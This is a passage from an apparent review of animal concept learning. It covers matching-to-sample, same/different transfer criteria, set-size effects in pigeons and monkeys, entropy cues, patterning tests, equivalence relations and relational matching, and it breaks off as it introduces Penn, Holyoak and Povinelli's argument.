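Four birds per group is a very small sample. Guessing does not plausibly explain the scores, since four guessing birds with 50 trials each would usually average between 43% and 57%. The comparison between groups is weaker, because one unusual pigeon contributes a quarter of its group's average. It is supported by the fact that both experiments, with 40 birds in total, found that transfer increased with the number of pecks.

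The later replication, by Wright and his co-workers in 2008, is more of a problem. They again trained pigeons on half of the displays, with either 1 or 20 pecks at the sample. This time the birds transferred to the untrained displays but not to new pictures, as if–then rules predict. Other measures suggested that the birds had also partly memorised the displays. The number of pecks had no systematic effect.

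The position of the screen may explain the difference. In the earlier experiments it lay in the floor of the chamber, so the pigeons pecked down at the pictures as they would at seeds on the ground. According to the replication, an upright screen, which is the traditional arrangement, might lead to a different kind of learning. Whatever the reason, pigeons partly learned if–then rules in another apparatus, so the 1997 result no longer supports a general claim that they don't learn such rules. It applies only to the apparatus and training used.

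Some training procedures still require many pecks at the sample. In *Temporal dynamics of task switching and abstract-concept learning in pigeons*, for instance, birds trained with an apple, a duck and a grape had to peck the sample 20 to 25 times. Since this was the standard training, we cannot tell from it what effect fewer pecks would have had.

In 2018, Zentall and two co-workers used a different test, in which every colour was familiar. They trained pigeons with four colours but showed each sample with only one wrong option, so a red sample might always come with red and green side colours. When they replaced the green with blue, the pigeons' accuracy fell somewhat but stayed fairly high. When they replaced the red side colour instead, so that neither option matched, the birds performed at chance. Pigeons that had memorised whole displays should have struggled with both changes. These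 birds had apparently learned what to choose and not much about what to avoid, as Skinner proposed. But birds with the general matching rule would produce the same results, because they too would peck red after a red sample and have no matching colour to choose when red was missing. The results are therefore evidence against memorised displays, but they don't show whether the pigeons had learned one general rule or a separate rule for each colour.

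Birds trained to choose the colour that did not match gave the opposite result. They did well when the matching colour was there to avoid, but performed at chance when it was not. An if–then rule can therefore take the form "if the sample is red, avoid red", and a bird with this rule may be as accurate in training as one that has learned which colour to choose.

The 2022 experiment by Zentall and colleagues complicated this. They replaced one side colour with a colour from the bird's other task, and accuracy fell from about 90% to about 70%, whichever side colour they replaced. We would expect this if a bird went by the colour to choose on half of its trials and the colour to avoid on the other half. Each replacement would remove the colour the bird needed on half of the test trials, so it would be 50% right on those and 90% right on the rest, which averages 70%. But memorised displays could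 also produce scores above chance, because a display with one changed colour still has two colours in their old places, and a pigeon may treat it as similar to the display it knows.

There may also be fewer rules than samples. Pinto and Queiroz (2024), in *Exploring boundary conditions of the single-code/default strategy in pigeons*, describe a strategy for symbolic tasks where one choice is correct after one particular sample and another after all the rest. It needs only two rules, one for that sample and a default for everything else. With seven samples, this replaces seven rules with two. A pigeon with a default rule would make the default choice every time it met a new sample. On a test where each choice is correct equally often, it would score 50%, the same as a bird that was guessing.

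## General rules: matching, sameness and difference with new items

Only a general rule helps an animal when the sample is new, so researchers test for one by showing the animal new pictures and checking whether it still answers correctly. They have argued for decades about which pictures count as new and how many correct answers are enough.

### Three criteria for a transfer test

Katz and colleagues proposed three criteria in 2007. First, the test items must be new and look unlike the training items. The tests that took pigeons from red and green to yellow and blue fail this criterion because the new colours were not different enough. A test trial also should not mix new items with old ones, because the animal may then choose correctly by exclusion. If the sample is a new candle and the options are the candle and the familiar apple, a bird can reject the apple because it has learned to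 choose the apple when the sample is an apple.

New items can also be too similar to the old ones in less obvious ways. Hoeschele, Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees (Poecile atricapillus)*, taught chickadees to tell sequences of identical notes from sequences of different notes. The birds could still do this with new notes inside the range of pitches used in training, but showed only limited transfer to pitches outside it. Testing only within the training range would have made their rule look more general than it was.

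The second criterion is that no test item should appear twice, a precaution Wright also took, because animals can become very good at learning from a single showing. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that had to choose between two objects, one of which hid food. After several trials he gave them a new pair, and he repeated this for hundreds of pairs. Thomas, in *Learning to learn*, explains that six trials per pair later became the usual practice. The monkey can only guess on the first trial, but the result shows which object is right on the other five. If it found food, it should choose the same object again, and if not, it should switch, a strategy known as "win-stay, lose-shift". In a comparison of six species published in 1965, the best performer, a rhesus monkey, was right on 85% of second trials after 400 problems.

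Harlow called this a learning set. It is a general rule because it works for any pair of objects, but it only tells the animal how to use the last result. An animal can follow it without comparing the objects, so it doesn't require a rule about sameness or difference. Thomas describes a 1998 experiment he did with Bailey, in which three rats chose among three scented ping-pong balls and the correct ball was the one that smelled different. Each problem lasted five trials. The rats were at chance on the first trial of new problems, so they had not learned to pick the odd smell. On the second trial of problems 16 to 30, they were right 87% of the time. If they did equally well on the remaining three trials, their average over all five would have been about 76%, compared with 33% for guessing. Anyone who looked only at that average would have concluded that the rats had learned an oddity rule.

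(Researchers for a time ranked species by their second-trial scores. J. M. Warren, who had suggested this, gave it up in 1974, because most of the problems were visual and primates see better than most other mammals. The rats' scores with smells bear him out, since a rat in his own comparison had managed only 60% after 1,800 problems.)

The third criterion is full transfer, which means that the animal must do as well with new items as with familiar ones. Suppose a pigeon scores 90% on familiar pictures and 70% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. It might be using the rule on half of the new trials and guessing on the other half, which averages (90 + 50) / 2 = 70%. It might have no rule and go by resemblance on every trial, with the new pictures similar enough to the old ones for it to score 70%. Or it might have the rule but do worse because the pictures are unfamiliar. Katz and colleagues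 therefore regard partial transfer as inconclusive. They argue that if an animal can learn the rule, some kind of training should get it to do equally well on new and familiar items.

The full-transfer criterion is too strict in one respect. A bird that has the general rule but also remembers some training pictures will do better on those and so fail. The criterion may also be too lenient, because after training with hundreds of pictures, almost any new picture may resemble an old one. Full transfer is good evidence of a general rule only if the experimenter can show that resemblance doesn't explain it.

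### The number of training pictures

Katz, Wright and their co-workers applied these criteria to capuchin monkeys, rhesus monkeys and pigeons in experiments between 2002 and 2006. They used the same/different task with two pictures and a white box, and started each animal on only eight pictures. After learning the task with these, the animal had six test sessions, each made up of 90 trials with familiar pictures and 10 with new ones. The experimenters then repeatedly doubled the training set, up to 128 pictures for the monkeys and 1,024 for the pigeons, and tested the animals again at every size except 16. Each test used 90 new pictures, which the animal saw only once.

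Pigeons trained with eight pictures showed no transfer to new ones. As the training set grew, all three species did better with new pictures. The experimenters found no reliable difference in accuracy between new and old pictures once the set reached 128 pictures for the monkeys and 256 for the pigeons. A small difference could have remained, because each animal had only 60 test trials at each set size, and an animal whose true accuracy is 80% will often score five points above or below that on 60 trials.

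The improvement might have come from months of practice, or from the tests themselves, which by the end had shown each pigeon 420 new pairs. To check this, the experimenters kept some pigeons on the original eight pictures and tested them at the same points in training. These birds never transferred, and neither did birds that trained on eight pictures and were tested only once, at the end. The control for the rhesus monkeys was one animal, which did better on its second and third tests and then fell back to chance on the fourth. This result is harder to interpret, but the monkey had not acquired a stable rule.

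A larger set of pictures makes memorising much less useful. Half of the 100 trials in a session showed different pictures. With eight pictures there are 56 different pairs, so each comes up about once a session. With 256 pictures there are 65,280, so each comes up about once in 1,300 sessions. A bird could still do well in training by memorising only the 256 pairs of identical pictures and answering "different" to everything else. Pigeons can remember so many photographs that this should be possible. But the bird would then answer "different" to every new pair and score 50% on the test, so full transfer rules this strategy out.

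To check whether the animals were relying on resemblance, the experimenters asked people to rate how similar the test pictures were to the training pictures. The animals' accuracy on new pictures showed little or no correlation with these ratings. This is the right kind of check, because an animal that relies on resemblance should do worse as the pictures become less like the training pictures. However, the check assumes that pigeons and people find the same pictures similar, and nobody knows how far this is true.

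Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, raise a different objection. The pigeons had to peck the upper picture before the lower one appeared, so they could have pecked the lower picture whenever it looked like something they had just seen, and the white box otherwise. This would work with new pictures too, and would work better with a larger training set. With eight pictures, each one turns up about every five trials, so almost every picture looks recent, whereas with 256 most pictures appear no more than once in a session. A recency rule would therefore also make transfer grow with set size. The objection remains open for the pigeons, but the capuchins saw both pictures at once, without touching the upper one first, and still reached full transfer.

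"Peck what you have just seen" would still be a general rule by the definition used here, since it covers any picture. But it differs from "peck if the two are the same", and the transfer test can't distinguish between them.

### Whether pigeons need more examples than monkeys

The difference between 128 and 256 pictures may be due less to pigeons themselves than to how their training began. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues started three groups on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The 32-picture group learned as fast as earlier birds that had started on eight, and transferred better than those birds did when their set reached 32. Early training with few pictures seems to give pigeons a habit of memorising that they later have to overcome. They do overcome it, since *Training with Different Initial Set Sizes and Same/Different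 Concept Learning in Pigeons*, a conference presentation of this line of work, reports that all groups ended at around 80% correct with new pictures.

The birds that started on 1,024 pictures were only somewhat slower to learn the task. They had little chance to memorise anything first, so this result counts against Wright's suggestion that memorising helps a pigeon discover the general rule, at least in this task.

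Wright Lab's website attributes the pigeons' need for more pictures to this carryover from small sets, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the monkeys also started on eight pictures and had caught up with their own baseline by 128. Either the early training did the monkeys less harm or they needed fewer examples to begin with. The lab's broader conclusion, that the species differ in how much training they need and not in whether they can learn the rule, fits the results better.

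Results from other birds support this. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* reports that these relatives of the crow reached full transfer somewhere between 64 and 128 pictures, much like monkeys. Their accuracy with new pictures rose linearly with the logarithm of the set size, so going from 8 pictures to 16 helped about as much as going from 64 to 128. Magpies also reached full transfer with 128 pictures, though they depend much less on stored food. This suggests that the nutcrackers' success doesn't depend on a special talent for comparing things that came from having to find the seeds they bury. Wright, Kelly and Katz (2021), in *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds*, bring together the experiments on two primate and three bird species, all of which started with eight pictures.

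Set size also matters in matching. In 1988 Wright and his co-workers trained one group of pigeons to match with 152 pictures and another with two. The first group transferred fully to new pictures, while the second performed at chance. Yet in Wright's 1997 experiment, birds that pecked the sample 20 times transferred fully after training with three cartoons. Because of this result, Katz and Wright also used 20 pecks in the same/different task, but their pigeons showed no transfer after training with eight pictures.

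Katz and colleagues list several possible reasons for this discrepancy. Matching may be easier, because the bird only has to find the better of two options. In the standard theory of such judgements, having two options multiplies a learner's sensitivity by √2. This would raise a score of 80% to about 88%, but a bird with no sensitivity would stay at 50%, so this advantage can't account for the difference between full transfer and none.

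The number of displays doesn't explain the difference either. According to *Comparing Concept Learning in Matching-to-Sample and Same/Different by Pigeons*, another conference presentation, transfer increases similarly in the two tasks with the number of displays the training pictures can make. Three cartoons make 12 matching displays and eight pictures make 64 same/different pairs, so on this measure the matching birds should have transferred less than the same/different birds.

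The apparatus, which Katz and colleagues also mention, is a likelier reason. The same/different birds pecked at an upright screen. So did the birds in the 2008 replication of Wright's matching experiment, and they did not transfer to new pictures either. This removes most of the conflict between the results of the two tasks, but it does not explain why birds succeeded with Wright's floor screen.

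The number of pictures an animal needs to reach full transfer can vary within a species. Pigeons trained to choose the picture that does *not* match the sample did so with only 24, perhaps because they have some preference for the odd item from the start.

### Variety as a cue in larger arrays

Pigeons learn the same/different task much more readily when the display contains many items. In experiments by Edward Wasserman, Michael Young and others, pigeons saw 16 small icons, either all identical or all different, and pecked one of two places to report which. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes how the birds learned the task and transferred it to new icons, which would seem to satisfy the usual test for a general rule.

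But a display of 16 different icons also has much more variety in it, and variety is a feature of the whole display that doesn't depend on which icons it contains. Young and Wasserman measured it by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the proportion of icons of a given kind, and the sum runs over all the kinds in the display. If all 16 icons are identical, there is only one kind, with *p* = 1, and the entropy is 0 because log₂ 1 = 0. If all 16 are different, each kind has *p* = 1/16. Since log₂(1/16) = −4, each kind contributes 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits, for a total of 4 bits.

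| Display | Entropy in bits | Correct answer if "same" means all alike |
|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 | Same |
| 8 identical icons and 8 others, all different | 2.5 | Different |
| 16 different icons | 4 | Different |
| 2 identical icons | 0 | Same |
| 2 different icons | 1 | Different |

A learner with the rule "same if all alike" should answer "different" as often to the second display as to the third. The pigeons instead gave gradually fewer "different" answers as the number of different icons fell. The bottom row is an even clearer test, because two different icons have an entropy of only 1 bit, which is closer to the 0 of the "same" displays than to the 4 of the "different" ones. A bird that goes by entropy should therefore tend to call them "same". Katz and colleagues report that the pigeons did this in one of Young and Wasserman's experiments and were at chance in another.

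Entropy doesn't explain every result with arrays. In a 1997 experiment by Cook, Katz and Cavoto, the "different" displays contained one odd item among several identical ones, and accuracy fell from 81.5% with six items to 78.3% with four and 74.7% with three. If the birds had relied on entropy alone, accuracy should have risen, because one odd item in six gives 0.65 bits and one in three gives 0.92. But the odd item stands out less in a smaller group, and Katz and colleagues think the birds relied partly on how much it stood out. The two kinds of array thus seem to provide different cues, both of which carry over to new items.

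This is why Katz and colleagues insist on two-item displays. A pair can't contain an odd one out, and its entropy has only two values, 0 when the items are the same and 1 when they are different. Detecting variety in a pair is the same as detecting a difference between two things, so the distinction no longer matters. The array experiments still show that pigeons can respond to a property of a whole display whatever icons it contains, which is more than learning the value of particular icons.

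### The patterning test

In all of these tests, resemblance and the general rule lead to the same answers. If a new pair of identical pictures resembles an old identical pair, an animal would answer "same" whether it used resemblance or the rule. Shanks and Darby (1998), in *Feature-Based and Rule-Based Generalization in Human Associative Learning*, used a task in which resemblance and the rule lead to opposite answers.

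The participants learned which foods gave an imaginary patient an allergic reaction. Foods A and B each caused a reaction when eaten alone, but not when eaten together. Psychologists write this as A+, B+, AB−. Two other foods followed the opposite pattern (C−, D−, CD+). In both cases, a pair has the opposite effect from its members. A person can learn this rule or memorise the six facts, and *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations* points out that the answers in training will look the same either way.

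Suppose the person then learns E+ and F+, and must predict what happens when the patient eats E and F together. We can work out the Rescorla–Wagner prediction by treating each pair as an extra cue with its own value. A and B settle at 1 each, so the pair AB has to settle at −2 to bring the total to 0. C and D settle at 0, and the pair CD at 1. E and F settle at 1 each, but the pair EF is new and has no value yet. The total for EF is therefore 2, so this learner expects a reaction even more strongly than for E alone, whereas a learner with the rule of opposites expects none.

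| What the learner has learned | Prediction for EF after E+ and F+ | Prediction for EF after E− and F− |
|---|---|---|
| Values of features | Reaction | No reaction |
| Each display as a separate pattern | Guess | Guess |
| The rule "a pair has the opposite effect" | No reaction | Reaction |

Training has to include both of the original problems. A learner trained only on A+, B+, AB− might expect nothing from EF just because EF is a pair and the only pair it knows led to nothing. Adding C−, D−, CD+ rules this out, because pairs then lead to a reaction half the time.

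Shanks and Darby found that some participants went by features and others by the rule. Those who had mastered the training problems were much more likely to use the rule. According to Maes and colleagues, later experiments found that about half of the people who master the problems use the rule. When people have to do a second task at the same time, even those who have mastered the problems go by features.

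Maes and colleagues then gave the test to 24 rats, which pressed a lever for water, with sounds and lights in place of foods. The rats had solved both problems after about four days, but training on them lasted 27. Half of the rats then learned E+ and F+, and the other half E− and F−. When EF was first presented, the first group pressed about 34 more times in 30 seconds than the second, as expected if rats generalise from features. None of the rats met the criterion for using the rule. In a similar task, in which 48 students pressed a space bar for gold coins, 26 met it.

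Experimenters showed pigeons Chinese characters, singly or in pairs, and the birds had to choose left or right. Some tests went from single characters to a new pair, and others from a pair to its single characters. Subjects that used the rule would score above 50% on these new displays, those that memorised each display separately would score about 50%, and those that relied on features would score below 50%. The six pigeons that reached the test scored between 6% and 38%. Of 25 people who did the same task, 16 scored above 50%.

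The figure for people is a little high. Each person had about 24 trials with new displays, and three of the 16 got only 54% or 58% of these right, which someone could easily do by guessing. But the highest scores among people were 88%, well above any pigeon's.

One objection to the comparison is that the pigeons had learned less well. Only one of them reached the 80% criterion in the last stage before the test, and earlier experiments suggest that people need to get about 90% right in training before most of them use the rule. The individual scores partly answer this objection. Three pigeons and three people got between 79% and 81% right on the familiar displays during the test session. The three people got 71% to 75% of the new displays right, and the three pigeons got 6% to 25%. Six individuals are too few to settle the matter, but these people and pigeons did about equally well on familiar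 displays and mostly gave opposite answers to new ones.

A more serious objection is that the animals saw only one problem of each kind. People in these experiments usually get at least two, and they have met the idea of opposites many times before. Pigeons trained on same/different fail with new pictures after 8 examples and succeed after 256. By that standard, two patterning problems are far too few to show that a pigeon can't learn the rule. Maes and colleagues accept this and suggest that more examples might help. They also point out that the rule of opposites is hard and that rats have carried over simpler rules about the order of events. Rats can also learn to match smells. In one experiment, after training with 20 or more smells, three out of four rats did well above chance with new ones.

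## Concepts: what more is needed than a rule that transfers

A pigeon trained with enough pictures can answer "same" or "different" about pictures it has never seen, but researchers disagree about whether it then has the concept of sameness. Herrnstein's criterion for a concept was that new learning about some members of a class should spread to the rest. Murray Sidman's was that the learner treats linked items as interchangeable, and David Premack's was that it can match one relation to another. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that anyone who has concepts can recombine them freely. An animal can meet one of these criteria and fail another, and it can meet Herrnstein's without having a general rule about any relation.

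### Learning that spreads through a class

Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues, in *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*, explain what separates concepts from open-ended categories on Herrnstein's scale in *Levels of stimulus control* (1990). If an experimenter changes what some members of a class lead to, the animal should also change its response to the other members, by more than the similarity between members can explain. A pigeon that pecks at a new tree only because it looks like familiar trees does not meet this criterion.

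Vaughan published a test of this kind in 1988. He divided 40 slides of trees arbitrarily into two sets of 20, so that appearance did not distinguish the sets, and gave pigeons food for pecking at only one of them. Once the pigeons had learned this, he switched the food to the other set, and he repeated the switch many times. Eventually, after a switch, the birds needed to see only a few slides before they changed their response to all the others.

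Critics replied that after so many swaps with the same slides, the birds might have learned to reverse each slide separately. Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018) tested this with two macaques in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories*. Fruit juice followed four of eight pictures and salt water followed the other four, until the experimenters swapped the outcomes without warning. After more than 200 sessions, the monkeys always got the first picture wrong after a swap, but in about 90% of sessions they then got the other seven right.

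The experimenters then introduced new pictures every day. The monkeys had never seen these pictures change outcome, yet after the first swap one monkey took an average of 2.4 rounds to get all eight pictures right in a single round, and the other took 2.0. Two rounds is the best possible, because a monkey can't anticipate an unannounced swap and so gets the first picture wrong. These results are hard to explain if each picture needs its own history of reversals. Sets of up to 20 pictures took longer to learn but did not measurably slow the reversal, although with only 23 sessions for one monkey and 14 for the other, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

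Another possible explanation is that the monkey remembers the last outcome of each picture and, after a surprise, expects the opposite of everything it remembers. That would be a general rule about surprises, and the monkey would not have to group the pictures to use it. The rule would work because both sets always changed together. An experimenter could rule out this explanation by using four sets and reversing one at a time, since a monkey that reversed all its expectations would then get the other three sets wrong.

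*Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) describes a test that needs no reversals. Pigeons first learned to choose a circle after a red or vertical-line sample, and a dot after a green or horizontal-line sample. Then, with only the red and green samples, they learned to choose blue after red and white after green. When the line samples returned with blue and white as the options, most of the birds chose blue after vertical lines and white after horizontal lines, though they had not been trained on those pairings.

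Peter Urcuioli, who ran this experiment with Zentall and others in 1989, later showed how a chain of associations could produce the result. Red makes the bird expect the circle, and while the bird learns to choose blue after red, that expectation becomes linked to blue. Vertical lines also make it expect the circle, so they lead it to choose blue as well. This explanation predicts that transfer should fail if the bird learns two choices for each sample instead of two samples for each choice, because the samples then share no expected circle, and transfer typically does fail. A learner that has only associations can therefore meet Herrnstein's criterion, provided that some of them connect through a shared expectation.

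The shared expectation can be very crude. Zentall, Wasserman and Urcuioli (2014), in *Associative Concept Learning in Animals*, report an experiment in which some samples led to five food pellets and others to one, while a second set of samples led to food after either 1 second or 15 seconds. What the birds learned about the five-pellet samples carried over to the short-delay samples. The two kinds of sample had nothing in common except that a relatively good outcome followed each. If they form a class, it is the class of things associated with good outcomes, and any animal that can prefer one outcome to another may have it.

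The criterion can also be too strict. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarises a 1989 experiment with pigeons that could already sort 48 pictures into groups. The experimenters taught them new responses to four of the pictures, and the birds did not extend these to the other 44. The birds may have had no classes, or four examples may have been too few to show them that the change applied to whole classes. Vaughan's birds, after all, had been through many swaps before a few slides were enough. Some learning also should not spread. A child who learns that one dog is called Rex should not conclude that every dog is, so someone with a concept of dogs also has to know which facts hold for the whole class.

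### Interchangeable items

Sidman took his criterion from mathematics, where an equivalence relation is reflexive (everything is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A) and transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C). He asked whether a learner taught a few links between unlike things will supply the rest without being taught them.

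Suppose the A items are a circle and a cross, the B items are red and green, and the C items are vertical and horizontal stripes. An experimenter teaches an animal to go from A to B and from B to C.

| Link | Sample and correct choice | Number of pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Taught, A to B | Circle, red; cross, green | 2 |
| Taught, B to C | Red, vertical; green, horizontal | 2 |
| Reflexive | Each of the six items with itself | 6 |
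| Symmetric | Red, circle; green, cross; vertical, red; horizontal, green | 4 |
| Transitive, A to C | Circle, vertical; cross, horizontal | 2 |
| Symmetric and transitive, C to A | Vertical, circle; horizontal, cross | 2 |

Four taught pairings thus yield 14 untaught ones. Experimenters usually test these on unrewarded trials so that the animal cannot learn the pairings during the test, as *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* explains.

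Most people with normal language pass all these tests easily. Jitsumori and colleagues, reviewing the evidence up to about 2002, found that animals mostly do not. Pigeons had generally failed both symmetry and transitivity. Monkeys had passed transitivity in one study and failed it in another. One chimpanzee showed transitivity, but only after training in symmetry. One of three other chimpanzees showed symmetry, but it disappeared over the test sessions. The best evidence came from a sea lion that Ronald Schusterman and David Kastak tested.

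Jitsumori and colleagues thought that matching tasks might suit animals badly, so they combined Sidman's criterion with Vaughan's reversals. Four pigeons saw eight patterns of lights, four in each of two sets. The experimenters repeatedly reversed the sets, at first with only two patterns from each set at a time. This linked A with B, C with D, A with C, and B with D, but never A with D or B with C. They then reversed one pattern from each set and checked whether the birds also reversed their responses to the pattern that had never changed together with it. Two of the four birds did so for one of the two untaught links. This is some evidence of transitivity, but testing four birds on two links each gave eight chances to find it.

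Pigeons can pass a symmetry test under special conditions. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, describe experiments in which a pigeon saw a sample picture and then a second picture, and pecking the second brought food only if the two went together. Birds that also practised matching pictures to themselves were more likely to show symmetry. Urcuioli proposes that pigeons treat a circle shown first and a circle shown second as two different things. A bird trained to peck red after a circle has therefore learned nothing about a circle shown second, but practice at matching the circle to itself links the circle it sees first with the circle it sees second.

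His theory also predicted that, with a different set of rewarded pairings, pigeons would respond more to the reverse of a *wrong* pairing than to the reverse of a right one, and an experiment confirmed this. So a pigeon may pass a symmetry test because of the particular combinations that brought food, not because it understands that links run both ways. Extra practice at identity matching also does not readily produce symmetry when the bird has to choose between two pictures at the sides.

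The human evidence has its own weakness. Chartier and Fagot reviewed 37 studies of symmetry in people and found that in nearly all of them the sample was still on the screen with the choices, or the instructions hinted that the links ran both ways. Navarro and Wasserman avoided this with a task in which symmetry causes mistakes. A person might have to choose coloured pattern A after seeing object 1, but when pattern A was the sample, object 2 was correct and object 1 was sometimes the wrong option. Someone who links object 1 and pattern A in both directions will be drawn to that wrong option. People did make more mistakes on these trials than on comparable trials where symmetry didn't favour the wrong option, even when the sample disappeared a second before the choices appeared. Four pigeons in an earlier version of the task made no more mistakes on such trials than on comparable ones.

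Symmetry therefore seems to come much more easily to people than to other animals, but it is less clear that it belongs in a definition of concepts. Jitsumori and colleagues note that young children, and adults whose language is not fully developed, tend to fail at least one of the tests without extra training. Few people would deny that they have concepts. Many relations are also not symmetric. Smoke can mean fire even if the reverse doesn't hold, and someone who treated "is the mother of" as symmetric would have misunderstood it. Equivalence is a good model of how a word stands for a thing, which is one reason it interests language researchers, but it leaves out much of what people do with concepts.

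### Matching one relation to another

In relational matching, the sample is a pair of objects. After seeing two padlocks, the learner should choose two cups rather than a pencil and an eraser. After seeing a shoe and a ball, it should choose the pencil and eraser. No item in the sample appears among the choices, so looking for the same object doesn't help.

Zentall and colleagues review the tests with chimpanzees. Premack's chimpanzee Sarah, who had learned an artificial language of plastic tokens, could do the task. In 1997 Thompson, Oden and Boysen tested Sarah and three other chimpanzees that had no such language but had learned to choose a heart after two identical objects and a diagonal line after two different ones. The symbols did not appear in the test, and the experimenters rewarded every relational choice, right or wrong, so the animals could not learn the answers during the test.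 The three chose correctly on 80.1% to 87.5% of trials, about as often as Sarah.

Infant chimpanzees without symbol training failed to match relations, whatever other training they received. The same infants had learned ordinary matching with just a lock and a cup, and then matched new objects on the first test trial, so they already had the general rule.

They did notice the relations, though. After handling a pair of identical objects, an infant spent longer on a new pair whose objects differed from each other than on a new identical pair. After handling a pair that differed, it spent longer on a new identical pair. Human infants show a similar pattern in their looking times at seven months, but children cannot reliably choose the matching relation until they are at least three to five. So an animal may notice a relation without being able to use it to make a choice.

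Thompson and Oden think symbols close this gap by turning the task into ordinary matching. On their account, a chimpanzee thinks of the heart when it sees two padlocks and again when it sees two cups, then matches heart to heart. This would make relational matching much easier to explain, but not obviously less conceptual, since a label that applies to every identical pair, and that the animal can use in a new task, is close to what many people mean by a concept.

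Labels help children too. Rattermann and Gentner gave a child and an experimenter three objects each, in decreasing size. The experimenter hid a sticker under one of hers, and the child had to look under the object in the same position in their own set. The experimenter's middle object was the same size as the child's largest, so a child who went by appearance would look in the wrong place. Three-year-olds were right 54% of the time with plain objects and 32% with detailed ones; guessing would give 33%. Five-year-olds scored 95% and 68%. When the experimenters called the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", three-year-olds reached 84%. Four to eight weeks later, those who had learned the labels still scored 62%, compared with 28% for those who had not.

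Symbols did not do the same for macaques. In experiments by Flemming and his colleagues, monkeys first learned to tell rows of eight identical icons from rows of eight different ones, and the experimenters then shortened the rows to two. A pink background meant that the identical row was correct, and a black background meant that the row of different icons was correct. The monkeys then matched pairs to pairs with about 95% accuracy while the background colour was present. When the experimenters removed it, accuracy fell at once to about 55%, and no monkey improved markedly over 6,000 trials. Because the background alone gave the answer, a monkey could have scored 95% while ignoring the sample.

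Baboons and pigeons have done better with samples of 16 icons, all alike or all different. But when Fagot, Wasserman and Young reduced the number of icons, the baboons tended to treat two or four different icons as "same". They were apparently matching the amount of variety in the display, the cue that explains many results with large arrays.

For some years, only chimpanzees with symbol training had clearly passed the test with pairs. In 2011 Fagot and Thompson reported that six of 29 baboons had learned to match pairs after many thousands of trials, and could do it with new shapes. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and her colleagues reported that two hooded crows, trained only to match single cards by features such as colour and shape, matched pairs well above chance without any training on relations. Symbol training is evidently not necessary. Most of the baboons failed and the others needed long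 training, which suggests that the task is very hard for monkeys. The crows' immediate success is hard to reconcile with the infant chimpanzees' failure, but two crows are a small sample, and their long practice with several kinds of matching may have helped them as symbol training helped Sarah.

Two simpler tasks often come up in the same discussions. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and his colleagues taught honeybees to fly past a colour at the entrance of a maze and choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees went on to match striped patterns, and bees trained with smells went on to match colours. This transfer is impressive, but each choice still involved matching one thing to another, so it is evidence of a general rule rather than of a concept. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik let newly hatched ducklings follow a moving pair of objects that were either alike or different. When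 offered two new pairs, roughly two-thirds of the ducklings preferred the one with the relation they had followed. This test does involve a relation between pairs, but it measures a preference, as the infant chimpanzees' handling times did. Ducklings that preferred a certain amount of variety would behave the same way.

### Free recombination

Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* they have an idea of, and that *b* is *F*, for any object *b* they can think about. He called this the generality constraint. For example, someone who can think that the duck is hungry and that the apple is green can also think that the duck is green. On this view, a creature that could think only the first two thoughts would have two unstructured thoughts and no separate concepts of ducks and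 greenness.

Recombination is a different requirement from relational matching. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) lists 13 things people do with concepts. It distinguishes between analogy, which carries a relation from one domain to another, and composition, which builds a more complex concept from simpler ones within a domain.

We cannot ask an animal without language what it can think, but we can test whether it copes with new combinations of familiar parts. With four objects and four places there are 16 combinations, and an experimenter could train an animal on eight and test it on the rest. But separate habits would often be enough to pass. If the animal pecks one key for the object and another for the place, it can learn the two answers independently and get every new combination right without ever combining them. Honeybees illustrate the problem in nature. A returning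 forager's dance indicates both the direction and the distance of food, and any direction can go with any distance, but the dance combines only these two quantities and concerns only one subject.

A better test would use the same parts in different roles, such as a circle inside a square and a square inside a circle. Both displays contain a circle, a square and one shape inside another, so an animal could not tell them apart by adding up the parts. Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues (1989), in *Teaching pigeons an abstract relational rule*, came fairly close to this test by teaching four pigeons to report whether a dot was inside a closed curve. The birds learned nothing useful in 49 sessions and succeeded only after the experimenters coloured the inside bright red and then darkened it in steps to match the background. On curves and dot positions they had never seen, between 68% and 80% of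 their pecks went to the right kind of picture, compared with over 90% in training.

Herrnstein and colleagues distinguish describing a display by its features, however complicated, from applying a relation to the things in it. The transfer to new curves suggests that the birds had begun to apply a relation. But the dot was always the thing inside or outside and the curve was always the boundary, so the birds were never tested with a curve inside something else. When a picture had one dot inside and one outside, the birds pecked much as they did at rewarded pictures, so they seem to have looked for a dot on the rewarded side of the curve and ignored the other dot.

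The closest thing to a test with exchanged roles comes from Louis Herman's dolphins, which learned in the early 1980s to follow instructions made up of gestures. A dolphin could carry out combinations it had not met before, and it responded differently when the signs for two objects were swapped. This is good evidence of recombination in an animal, but the dolphins had to be taught a gesture language first, so we can't tell whether they had the ability before the training. Evans's constraint also covers every property the thinker has an idea of, so a finite number of successes can only make it more likely that the animal satisfies it. A failure is just as hard to interpret, because the animal may be able to recombine some of its concepts and not others. People may have limits of this sort too. Philosophers disagree about whether "the number seven is hungry" expresses a thought at all.

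### The argument that animals only compare variability

In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* that only humans represent relations as such. For them this means treating a relation as something with roles, which stays the same whatever fills the roles and however the things look, and which the thinker can use systematically in further reasoning. The part of their case that deals with sameness goes roughly like this:

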